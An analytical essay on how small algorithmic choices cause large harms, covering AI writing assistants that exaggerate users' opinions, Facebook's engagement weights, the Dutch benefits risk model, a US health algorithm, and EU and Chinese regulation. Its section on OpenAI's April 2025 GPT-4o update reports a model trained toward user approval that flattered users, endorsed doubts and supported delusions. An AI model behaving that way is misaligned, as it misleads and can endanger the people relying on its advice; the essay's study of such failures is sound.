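In all these writing experiments, researchers had deliberately slanted the assistant. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) instead tested ordinary versions of Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. They asked 1,501 British adults for their opinions on three political proposals each. Participants gave each opinion as a score from 0 to 100, as bullet points and as a paragraph. A model received one of these three versions and wrote its own paragraph, which the participant then had to edit until it reflected their opinion.

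They changed it only 23% of the time, and usually very little. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI version to their own, and in about half of those they said it expressed their opinion better. They had already written their own paragraph, so choosing the AI's version saved them no work.

Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. Most writers said they would not want AI to make them seem more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, warnings that AI tends to do this did not change how often people edited the paragraphs or how often they preferred them.

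A writer who leaves an AI paragraph unchanged is not necessarily careless. The raters compared two texts, and a clumsy paragraph can make its writer sound more moderate than she is, so the AI version may sometimes have been closer to what she thought. But the result weakens the idea that a person's approval makes a system's influence harmless. The average difference across 20 scales was 10.5 points when the model had only the writer's score, and 4.8 points when it had her full paragraph to rewrite. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat polishing the style of a finished judgment as a task that can be exempt from the high-risk rules. Röttger and colleagues tested political paragraphs, not judgments, but their result suggests that polishing can change more than style.

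They also cut the exaggeration by more than half, using a program that predicted how extreme each of several drafts would seem and chose the one closest to the writer's own paragraph. But writers then preferred the AI version in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. A company that judges its product by how often users accept the text would therefore have a reason not to make this change.

### How long the effects last and whether they cancel out

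Because participants were randomly assigned, there is little doubt that writing suggestions shifted opinions in these experiments. The cumulative effect of such shifts depends partly on how quickly they fade, which none of the experiments on search or writing described here measured. Suppose someone uses a slanted assistant once a week and each session adds the same shift. If a shift halves every day, the effect hardly accumulates, but if it halves every 30 days, the effect builds up to 6.7 times that of one session. An experiment that measures opinions only straight after one session could not distinguish the two cases.

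Epstein's group reports in *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* that shifts in opinion grow when people repeatedly see similarly biased content. This is some evidence that the effects accumulate, but only when every exposure favours the same side.

Rival products could offset one another. If a share q of writers uses an assistant that shifts opinions by d, and the rest use one that shifts them equally far the other way, the average shift is

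(2q − 1) × d.

With d = 0.2 SD, the average shift is zero if users split evenly between two assistants with opposite slants, 0.04 SD if they split 60–40, and 0.2 SD if everyone uses the same assistant. Competition therefore helps only if the products have different slants. In Röttger's experiment, models from three competing companies changed how writers came across in the same direction on nearly every measure.

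Even then, the effect on an election could be small. If an assistant makes left-wing writers sound further left and right-wing writers sound further right, the average opinion that readers see may hardly change, even though the two sides seem further apart than they are. Readers' own opinions may also shift. When Röttger and colleagues showed paragraphs to another 7,996 people, the AI versions shifted readers' opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the human versions did, and 2.9 points further where the AI had most changed the impression of the writer.

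## Records of systems whose decisions looked minor

Experiments can measure what a ranking or a suggestion does, but they can't show why the people in charge thought it unimportant. Records of systems in use sometimes can. Four cases have fairly good records: Facebook's ranking formula, an update to ChatGPT, a Dutch model for checking benefit applications, and an American health programme.

### Facebook's points for reactions and comments

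In 2016 Facebook let users respond to posts with five emoji reactions, such as a heart or an angry face, as well as likes. It told the website Mashable in 2017 that its ranking counted reactions "a little more than likes". Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that, according to internal documents, reactions counted five times as much as likes.

This was one number in a formula that can use more than 10,000 signals, and the angry face was the least popular reaction. A 2020 document lists 429 million angry clicks a week, against 63 billion likes. Facebook had cut the weight to four in 2018, so the angry clicks counted as about 1.7 billion likes, less than 3% of the number of actual likes. But the clicks were concentrated on certain posts, so their effect was easy to miss in those totals. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found angry reactions much more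 often on misinformation, low-quality news and abusive political content.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* makes the fair objection that Facebook gave all five reactions the same weight, so it had not singled out anger. Hearts, with 11 billion clicks a week, must have affected far more posts.

In January 2018 Facebook reorganised its feed around what it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Nobody there presented the change as minor. Nieman Lab (2018) quotes Mark Zuckerberg's announcement that posts from friends, family and groups would take priority over those from businesses and media. But according to internal notes that Metz describes in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, staff had little more than a month to decide how many points each kind of interaction should earn. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful,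 and used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to predict how much more people would post if their posts got more feedback.

Facebook gave one point for a like, five for a reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a "significant" comment. A comment counted as significant if it had at least about five different words, whether it congratulated or insulted the author. Facebook then multiplied the total by a number that depended on how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

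Take a holiday photo with 60 likes and one significant comment, which earns 90 points. A post that starts a quarrel may get only 10 likes, but with 8 angry faces and 5 significant comments it earns

10 × 1 + 8 × 5 + 5 × 30 = 200 points.

If the people quarrelling were all strangers, the multiplier would reduce this to 60, so the formula gave some protection, though none against quarrels between friends.

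One Facebook employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied that it was possible. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes surveys from the summer of 2018, after the launch, in which many users felt that their feeds had got worse. That autumn the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed complained that the most divisive posts were doing best. In a November memo, a Facebook researcher reported that links from BuzzFeed and other popular publishers received more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. In April 2019 two researchers wrote that a Polish party's social media team had gone from 50% negative posts to 80%, and blamed the algorithm change.

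Some of this evidence is weak. BuzzFeed had just lost 13% of its traffic and had a commercial reason to complain. The Polish figure is the team's own estimate, and a party that runs negative campaigns may want to blame an algorithm for them. The comparison between angry reactions and misinformation is only a correlation. Milli's experiment on Twitter is better evidence that ranking by engagement favours angry posts, though it tested another company's formula.

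Facebook tested the new ranking three times on some of its users before launch. These tests could show how those users reacted, but probably not how publishers and political parties would. A party has little reason to rewrite its posts until the new ranking applies to the whole platform, rather than to a small share of its audience.

Facebook reversed the weights slowly, reducing that of all reactions to 1.5 in 2020 and that of the angry face to zero in September of that year. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. The documents Merrill and Oremus quote do not give the size of these declines. Facebook also raised the weight of hearts and stopped counting one-character comments in the same overhaul, so the change to the angry face may not explain all of the improvement.

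Staff also wanted to stop favouring posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. They did this for political and health content in spring 2020, after early tests reduced the spread of false posts. When Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it materially reduced MSI, the metric Facebook had introduced to improve people's well-being.

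Another fault came from two features that each seemed reasonable. Facebook could halve the score of a post it considered harmful, which would push most posts well down the feed, since an average post scored a few hundred. In 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Those posts still had 500 million after halving, so they stayed at the top.

In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then Facebook's head of global affairs, denied that the company ignored inconvenient research. He argued that some proposed fixes do more harm than good, and that reporters had picked quotations to suit their story. His general point is reasonable, but he did not discuss the weights. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said that ranking could not be the source of the world's divisions because some had been growing for decades, but Facebook's own researchers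 had made a weaker claim than the one he rejected.

The public learned all this because Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed more than 1,300 internal documents. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists the many documents they have since published, so readers can check some of the quotations in context.

### An update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

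On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The company expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions reports that it also supported delusions.

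The fullest record is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release. It is unusually frank, but it is a company's account of its own mistake.

OpenAI trains a model partly by having it write replies, scoring them on several reward signals, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The update combined several changes, including a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

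An invented example shows how harmless changes could combine in this way. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and has a 50% chance of a thumbs-up. A flattering one scores 0.6 and has a 90% chance. Training favours whichever has the higher value of

main score + w × (chance of a thumbs-up),

where w is the weight on users' approval. The frank reply wins as long as w is below 0.5. If three changes each add 0.2 to w, any two of them leave the frank reply ahead, by 1.00 to 0.96. All three put the flattering reply ahead, by 1.14 to 1.10. A company that tested the changes separately would find nothing wrong.

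The combined model generally looked good in OpenAI's automatic tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. It then gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. No release test measured flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage flattery.

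Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI weighed their unease against good test results and launched the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

A larger trial with users would not necessarily have helped. People often like flattery, so it scores as an improvement on a test that measures what they like, and adding participants would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong result.

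The company spent two days watching early use and reading feedback. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the model's previous version, which took about 24 hours. Facebook took more than three years to remove the weight on angry reactions. Flattery is easier to notice than a platform rewarding quarrels, because a user can see it in one conversation, while nobody can detect the other from one feed.

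OpenAI also admitted that it had not kept up with how people used ChatGPT. Many had begun asking it for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. Excessive praise matters little to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, but it could matter a good deal to someone deciding whether to stop taking medication. OpenAI did not estimate how many people had acted on bad advice, so the total harm is unknown.

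The company concluded, among other things, that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Taken literally, this is not much use, because a company that treats every change as large still has to decide which ones to examine most closely.

### The Dutch model that chose whom to check

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for those on low incomes. It pays in advance and settles the final amount later. In 2013 the tax authorities adopted a risk classification model to choose which applications an official should check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains how the model worked, drawing largely on an investigation by the country's data protection authority.

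The developers compared past applications that officials had classified as correct or incorrect. The model then scored each new application on several dozen risk factors, with higher scores for those that more closely resembled the incorrect ones. A self-learning algorithm could revise the scoring without a programmer specifying the changes. Low-scoring applications went through automatically. The highest-scoring ones went to an official, who could not see why they had scored so high.

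Many of the factors look harmless. A government list, *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen*, includes how far the applicant lived from the childcare centre and how often they had moved house. But another factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In a letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Finance (2022) also discussed the age of a person's citizen service number as a way the model used nationality, presumably because immigrants tend to get the number later in life.

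An official decided whether anyone had broken the rules, so the model could seem unimportant. But according to Amnesty International, families' payments stopped as soon as the model selected them. If childcare costs €1,000 a month, the bill for a family on the highest rate would rise from €40 to €1,000 before anyone had found an error.

Training a model on past checks can also make a bias worse. Suppose 10,000 citizens and 10,000 non-citizens apply, and 10% of each group make a mistake. Officials check 5% of the citizens and 20% of the non-citizens, and find 50 mistakes among citizens and 200 among non-citizens. If they record every unchecked application as correct, non-citizens appear four times as likely to make mistakes. A model trained on these records will send even more non-citizens for checking. It is uncertain whether the Dutch data had exactly this flaw, but Amnesty International's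 statement *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes a "discriminatory loop".

The data protection authority's July 2020 statement, *Methods used by Dutch Tax Administration unlawful and discriminatory*, identifies three unlawful practices. In May 2018 the tax authorities still held dual nationality records for about 1.4 million people, which they should have deleted in January 2014. They had used nationality when looking for organised fraud. They had also used it in the risk model, although entitlement depends on lawful residence, not citizenship. The regulator later fined the tax authorities €2.75 million, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

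Amnesty International called the use of the model racial profiling. The Dutch government replied that taking citizenship into account did not make nationality a risk factor. That reply is hard to accept, because the answer to the citizenship question helped determine the risk score.

### What the model did and what the law did

The rules that ruined people did not come from the model. The tax authorities could demand back everything they had paid, often tens of thousands of euros, because a signature was missing or the parents had paid their own share late. If they had labelled a parent a fraudster and were reclaiming more than €3,000, they assumed intent or gross negligence and refused to let the parent repay in instalments. Courts upheld the practice of reclaiming the full amount for years. Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021)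 quotes Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, who argued that the law had not required it.

Officials also discriminated without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. The tax authorities also had to recover enough money from supposed fraudsters to pay for their new methods, which gave them a reason to demand repayment even when the accusation was wrong.

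The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights compared how several processes treated people of foreign and Dutch descent. Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, published the results as odds ratios. A ratio of 8 means that the odds of being selected (the number of people selected divided by the number not selected) were eight times as high for people of foreign descent as for people of Dutch descent.

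| Process | Odds ratio, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classification model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| CAF, an anti-fraud programme | 16.10 | Cancelled |
| Rule for high allowances with high risk | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| Finding of intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| Fraud blacklist | 5.25 | 3.90 |

The model's disparity was large, but CAF's was almost twice as large. These figures do not adjust for income or family circumstances, which could explain part of the gap. They also do not isolate the effect of the citizenship factor, since other factors may have been more common among immigrants too.

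If officials had picked the same number of applications at random, the rules might have ruined a similar number of families, but fewer of them would have been immigrants. The model affected who was investigated, and the law and the officials largely determined what happened to them next. Under a milder law, the same biased selection would still have been unjust, but a family might have faced a few weeks' delay instead of losing its home.

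In 2016 and 2017, four government advisory bodies warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt. The tax authorities could also have learned about the discrimination, but they did not assess the model's effect on human rights before using it. The regulator began its investigation after two complaints. Dutch News (2019) reports that a childminding agency in Eindhoven had noticed a tax official keeping records on parents with dual nationality, and that a daycare centre in Almere had realised that half its parents had lost their benefit and that almost all of those who lost it had foreign backgrounds.

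The cabinet resigned in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry called the injustice unprecedented. By that summer, about 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. Nobody has established how many of them the model selected. The Dutch Ministry of Finance (2023) told parliament that in October 2022 it had hired the accounting firm PwC to find out whether officials had used the model for anything besides selecting applications. The ministry evidently could not be sure from its own records.

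The French Constitutional Council's rule against self-revising algorithms would probably not have stopped the Dutch model from selecting people, because an official made the final decision.

### Predicted cost as a measure of illness

American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose which patients with complicated conditions get extra help, in programmes that affect millions of people. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Choosing who gets extra help can seem harmless, because patients who are not chosen keep the care they already had. Robbins reasoned the same way about the program that listens for cardiac arrests.

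The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and health systems used that prediction to measure how ill the patient was. Sicker people tend to cost more, but the American health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, partly because Black patients have less access to care. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

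If cost equals need multiplied by access, a white patient with a need of 8 and full access costs 8, while a Black patient with a need of 10 and 75% access costs 7.5. If the cutoff for extra help is a cost of 8, the white patient qualifies and the sicker Black patient does not. This can happen even if the algorithm predicts both costs perfectly, so a seller who tested only the accuracy of its predictions would find no fault.

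Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm selected for additional help. According to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), correcting the disparity would raise their share to 46.5%.

The health systems could have suspected this bias without seeing the formula, if they knew that it predicted cost and that access to care was unequal. Measuring the bias took more work, and the researchers did it by comparing the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness in patients' records. An interpretable model of cost would have had the same bias, because the mistake was in what the model predicted.

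### Sorting, proxies and changes in use

The Dutch and American models both sorted people before a human or an institution acted, and the AI Act exempts preparatory tasks for roughly that reason. But the sorting did not leave the final outcome open in either case. Dutch parents lost their payments as soon as the model selected them, and patients whom the American algorithm passed over may never have reached anyone who could correct it. A later human check can catch people who were wrongly selected but usually misses those who were wrongly left out.

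All four systems also used a proxy, something easy to measure that stood in for what people wanted. Facebook used comments as a sign of meaningful contact, OpenAI used thumbs-up clicks as a sign of a good answer, the Dutch authorities used resemblance to past errors as a sign of a new one, and the health systems used cost as a sign of illness. A proxy may work well until someone selects strongly for it. For example, most long comments are probably friendly, but the posts with the most long comments may be the ones people are arguing about.

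The stakes could also change while the software stayed the same. One Facebook employee noted in 2019 that users in Myanmar took a laughing face on a serious post as an insult, yet the formula still boosted posts that received it. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies how media affect society, told Metz that people in Myanmar used Facebook more as a news service than to keep up with friends. A formula that Facebook had designed around friendship therefore helped determine what news they saw.

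Opacity caused the clearest harm in the Netherlands, where officials could not question a score and parents could not contest it. Keeping black boxes away from that decision would have helped. In the other three cases, an interpretable model could have caused much the same harm. Facebook's staff could read the weights, and the American error was the choice of target. OpenAI's engineers could not have found flattery by reading GPT-4o's weights, but testing for it might have revealed the problem before release.

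### Why known failures cannot give a failure rate

These cases became known because something went wrong. Many ranking changes make no difference, and those rarely get long reports. *News Feed FYI* describes how Facebook constantly tries out ranking updates and drops those that do not work well. The AI Incident Database includes the Facebook case, but it does not cover systems that caused no incidents.

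The number of known failures depends on three quantities:

known failures = (number of systems) × (share that do serious harm) × (share of those that anyone discovers).

The number of known cases alone doesn't show how many systems that looked minor have done serious harm, because people don't discover every case. For example, four known cases among 10,000 such systems would mean that 0.08% of the systems are harmful if people discover half of all cases, but 4% if they discover one in a hundred.

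OpenAI comes closest to giving a total. It reports five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, one of which prompted this withdrawal. Even a random sample of five updates with one failure would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 72% for the rate of such failures. These five are not a random sample, because people looked closely at them only after one had failed.

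Hindsight has a similar effect on how we judge warnings, such as the Facebook employee's concern about controversial posts. Employees of a large company raise many concerns, and newspapers rarely report the ones that come to nothing. We would need to know how often similar warnings proved wrong to judge how much weight Facebook should have given this one.

The use of a proxy likewise helps explain how these failures happened, but it would do little to identify the next one if most harmless systems use one too. Suppose 1% of systems do serious harm, and all of these use a proxy, as do 95% of harmless systems. Learning that a system uses a proxy then raises the chance that it is harmful only from 1% to about 1.05%.

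Other failures may also have gone unrecorded. The Facebook records came from one employee who decided to disclose them, and the Dutch investigation began with a daycare centre that happened to see enough families to notice a pattern. Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports the Dutch regulator's warning that government agencies still widely used ill-considered algorithms that discriminated against people.

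Feeds are especially hard to check. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) notes that researchers know little about whether Facebook's many ranking changes altered the visibility of news. Visibility is much easier to measure than belief. A parent knows when a benefit stops, and a ChatGPT user can see absurd praise, but someone whose opinions have shifted slightly because of a feed has nothing to report. Such failures could be rare, or common and almost never discovered.

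## Controls that do not need the stakes to be known beforehand

A regulator can impose duties on feeds based on something easy to count, such as the number of users, without knowing how often feeds do harm. A company can also release a change to a few people and measure the effects, or publish its ranking rules and let users choose different ones. All of these measures postpone the question of how high the total stakes are, so much depends on whether, and how soon, someone answers it.

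### Duties that begin at 45 million users

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) adds duties once a platform has 45 million monthly users in the EU. Five of its articles matter most for recommender systems:

| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | All online platforms except small firms | State in plain language the main factors behind recommendations and any options for changing them |
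| 34 | Very large platforms | Assess risks to elections, health, minors and fundamental rights, among other things, every year and before launching a feature likely to affect them critically |
| 35 | Very large platforms | Take reasonable and effective measures against those risks, which can include testing and changing the recommender system |
| 38 | Very large platforms | Offer at least one version of the recommender system that does not rely on profiling |
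| 40 | Very large platforms | Explain to regulators how their algorithms work and how they test them, and give approved researchers data for studying the risks |

Above the threshold, the duties apply whether or not a feed is harmless, and whether its ranking model is a black box or a list of three rules. But a network that everyone in Denmark used every day would still be about 39 million users below the threshold.

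Article 34 still relies on prediction, because the platform assesses its own risks. It does this every year while the system is running, so it has better evidence than a provider classifying a new product under the AI Act. However, the platform must assess a feature before launch only if the feature is likely to have a critical impact. A company that wrongly thinks a change is minor, as OpenAI did with its flattering update, would see no reason to assess it before launch.

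A company can repeat an assessment without learning from it. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), a press release of 3 December about scam advertisements, the European Commission complains that the risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual reports, although Meta had identified it.

### Enforcement against recommender systems

The EU has been slow to use these powers on ranking. Its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for breaching transparency duties. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists X's paid blue checkmark and poor advertising archive among the breaches. X had also given researchers too little access to data. In January 2026 the Commission extended an older investigation of X to all the systemic risks of its recommender systems, including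 the planned switch to one based on Grok, X's language model, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*. In July it objected to several design features of Instagram and Facebook, including personalised recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026).

In the most relevant case, the European Commission objects that the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more similar videos TikTok's feed recommends (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, 6 November 2026). The Commission thinks this can damage people's mental health when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

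*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) gives the fullest account of the investigation. Officials deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" videos. They argued that such a video can look harmless on its own but do damage when the feed shows hundreds or thousands like it. A test that assessed the stakes of each recommendation separately would have passed them all.

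The investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. One official said they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm." This supports Krishnan's view that auditors can judge a system from its outputs. But the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which also prevents outsiders from checking how well it established the harm.

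Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, reports that TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". The company can still contest them before a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its annual revenue. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie (2026), in *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch*, counts this as the fifth preliminary finding against TikTok, says none has yet had far-reaching consequences, and argues that the Commission could already intervene. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, sees the case as a sign of how hard it is to enforce duties to assess risk. No platform seems to have faced a final decision against it over how its feed ranks posts by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after the investigation began.

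The harm in the TikTok case builds up in one person's feed, where investigators can look for it. A tiny shift in the opinions of a whole electorate would be much harder to show. The DSA covers elections and civic discourse too, but the Commission does not yet seem to have found that a ranking system changed what people believe or how they vote.

### China's test of influence on opinion

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, put extra duties on services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Such a service must register with the internet regulator within ten working days of starting, describe its algorithm, assess itself and undergo a security assessment. Anyone who runs a recommender system must also let users turn off personalised recommendations.

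Unlike a count of users, this test could cover a small network that matters a great deal to journalists or students. The objection is that it serves censorship. The same rules require companies to promote "mainstream" values and spread "positive energy", so the state identifies influential services partly to shape public opinion through them.

The censorship comes from the duties about content, and another country could adopt the test without them, but the test itself also gives officials a lot of discretion. If they dislike a forum, they can decide that it is able to mobilise people more easily than they can decide that it has 45 million users. The DSA has some of this problem too, since "civic discourse" is a broad term, and Republicans in the US Congress have accused the EU of censorship. The TikTok case avoids much of this problem because it concerns how often the feed repeats a subject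 and does not require TikTok to remove anything. A similar case about political posts would be harder to keep neutral.

### Gradual rollout and holdout groups

In a gradual rollout, a company gives a new version to perhaps 1% of users, compares them with the rest, and extends the release in stages if nothing goes wrong. It can also keep a holdout group on the old version after everyone else has moved, which helps detect effects that take time to appear.

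When Twitter introduced its ranking algorithm in 2016, it left about 1% of users on a chronological feed. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) cites the company's resulting study, which found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. Twitter released the study in 2021, after the algorithm had been running for about five years. The study measured how widely politicians' posts spread, but not whether they changed anyone's mind.

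Whether such a comparison can detect an effect depends mostly on the number of people in it. Suppose there are n people in each of two groups, and the measure has a standard deviation of σ. Chance alone gives the difference between the two averages a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, δ, at the usual 5% significance level, δ must be about 2.8 times as large as that. Solving for n gives the rule of thumb

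n ≈ 16σ²/δ² people per group.

For an effect of 0.12 SD, like the shift in opinions on X, this is 16/0.12², or about 1,100. For 0.02 SD it is 40,000. For a yes-or-no outcome such as voting, with a rate of 50%, σ is 0.5, so a change of 0.4 percentage points requires

16 × 0.5² / 0.004² = 250,000 people per group.

Halving the effect to be detected quadruples the number of people needed. Researchers need fewer people if they also ask everyone the same questions before the experiment. If the earlier and later answers correlate at r, the number needed is multiplied by 1 − r², so with r = 0.8 the 40,000 becomes 14,400.

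A university can recruit two groups of 1,100. Assuming each completed survey costs $10, two groups of 40,000 would cost $800,000, which a few large research projects could afford. Two groups of 250,000 would cost $5 million, and it would be hard to find that many volunteers. In practice, only a platform, or a government working with one, could run a test that large.

A gradual rollout also limits the damage. In the earlier example, a change to a feed with 100 million users would lead to 100,000 fewer votes. Detecting that effect requires about four million people per group, or 4% of users. If the company stopped after exposing one group to the change, the loss would be reduced to about 4,000 votes. But it would have to wait for an election and the release of voting records before extending the change, and few companies would wait that long for something they thought was trivial.

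To include the effects users have on one another, a platform can change the feed for whole towns and compare them with other towns. People in the same town tend to resemble each other, so the number needed rises by the same factor as the variance of correlated errors,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of people in each town and ρ the correlation between them. With 10,000 people per town and a correlation of only 0.001, the factor is about 11. The 40,000 people per group become 440,000, or 44 towns.

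### Users as test subjects

A holdout group can miss a change that would protect it. In 2021 TikTok altered its algorithm to stop flooding users with harmful content, but kept 10% of its American users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year. The company wanted to know whether the safer feed made people use the app less. Stanciuc (2026) describes the test in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows*, drawing on Bloomberg's report of a confidential TikTok document.

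Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022, was one of the users on the old version. TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks. It judged that 73% had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but did not break its rules, and that almost 10% did break them. Nobody can tell from one case whether the new version would have saved him.

New York's attorney general has added the test to a lawsuit against TikTok. The company confirmed that some users may stay on the original version during its tests, but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026, *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens*). Two US senators have asked why TikTok put minors in control groups (Reddick, 2026, *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*).

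Holdouts are reasonable to defend when nobody knows which version is better. Without one, a company may never learn that a safety feature does not work, and releasing a change to everybody at once makes them all test subjects without producing useful results. This defence is much less persuasive when a company has built a protection and withholds it to find out how it affects usage.

The group also seems far larger than that purpose required. Detecting a change of 0.01 SD in time spent takes about 160,000 people per group, roughly 1% of the number TikTok held back. The company may have wanted to compare small subgroups, but it could have excluded minors and still had millions of adults. Medical researchers ask for consent, and an independent board can often stop a trial early. Platforms could adopt similar rules for risky tests with little difficulty, though telling people the purpose of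 a test may change how they behave.

A test's effects may persist after it stops, as they seem to have done on X, so measurement after release can come too late for the people in the first stage. A rollout to 1% of users would at least confine a lasting effect to that 1%. The company would also need to keep some new users off the algorithm from the day they join, because the algorithm may already have changed the opinions of long-standing users. To detect a shift of 0.12 SD, the company would need only about 1,100 of these new users and another 1,100 users for comparison.

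### Trials by outsiders

*Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes platforms' own tests as typically undisclosed and impossible to reproduce, and their collaborations with academics as rare and highly selective. Outside researchers can get around this with browser extensions, like those in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, but these can only rearrange or add to what the platform sends.

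Condom-Tibau and colleagues recommend experiments on open platforms such as Bluesky, a social network that separates the exchange of posts from the programs that rank them. A researcher can write a ranking program, offer it to volunteers, and assign some of them at random to a different one. The volunteers still read real posts from real people, and the researcher doesn't have to ask the company to change its own algorithm. Researchers have already used open platforms to study alternative feeds during major political events and to study apps that reduce emotional manipulation.

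Before a larger platform adopts a kind of ranking, such trials can show whether it tends to do harm. They are less useful for judging a feed already in use elsewhere. Bluesky's users may differ from TikTok's, the volunteers have to agree to an unfamiliar feed, and the result applies to the researcher's formula, which may be quite unlike TikTok's secret one.

### What X's published code reveals

People who can read a ranking rule can object to it without knowing how much harm it does. X is the best test of this because it has voluntarily published much of its code. The 2023 version multiplied a post's score by four for the poster's followers, and by two for everyone else, if the poster had paid for a blue checkmark. A reader could call that unfair without estimating how many people's opinions it changed. A file released at the time also gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like.

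Bekavac and Mayer examined the version from September 2025, which has about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back through the code until they reached its source or something X had not released. They found 13 such gaps, including the ranking model. The code contains 30 weights for different kinds of engagement, all set to zero by default. With those values every post would get the same base score, so the weights X uses must be set somewhere else.

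That version no longer uses the multipliers for paying users. Instead, the ranking model takes the author's checkmark as one of its inputs, and outsiders cannot see whether it raises or lowers a post's score. X had also added labels from Grok, such as "spam" and "low quality", without publishing Grok's instructions for applying them. Anyone could read the rule for paying users in 2023, but two years later it had become part of a black box, even though X had published more code.

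In January 2026 X released a rewritten system, built around a model adapted from Grok. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* quotes Elon Musk's promise to repeat the release every four weeks. The description that X (2026) published with its May version lists only one dated update, on 15 May. In it, X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most hand-written rules. The model predicts the probability that a user will take each of 15 actions on a post, based on what the user has liked, replied to and shared. The post's score is still a weighted sum of these probabilities, with negative weights for actions such as blocking or reporting the author, but the description does not give the values of the weights.

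X did include a small trained model that anyone can run. Outsiders can feed it posts and study its answers, but they can't assume that the much larger model behind the real feed would give the same answers. Removing hand-written rules removes one place to hide a boost for favoured accounts. But a model can learn from its training data to favour some accounts, and critics then can't point to a line of code that causes it.

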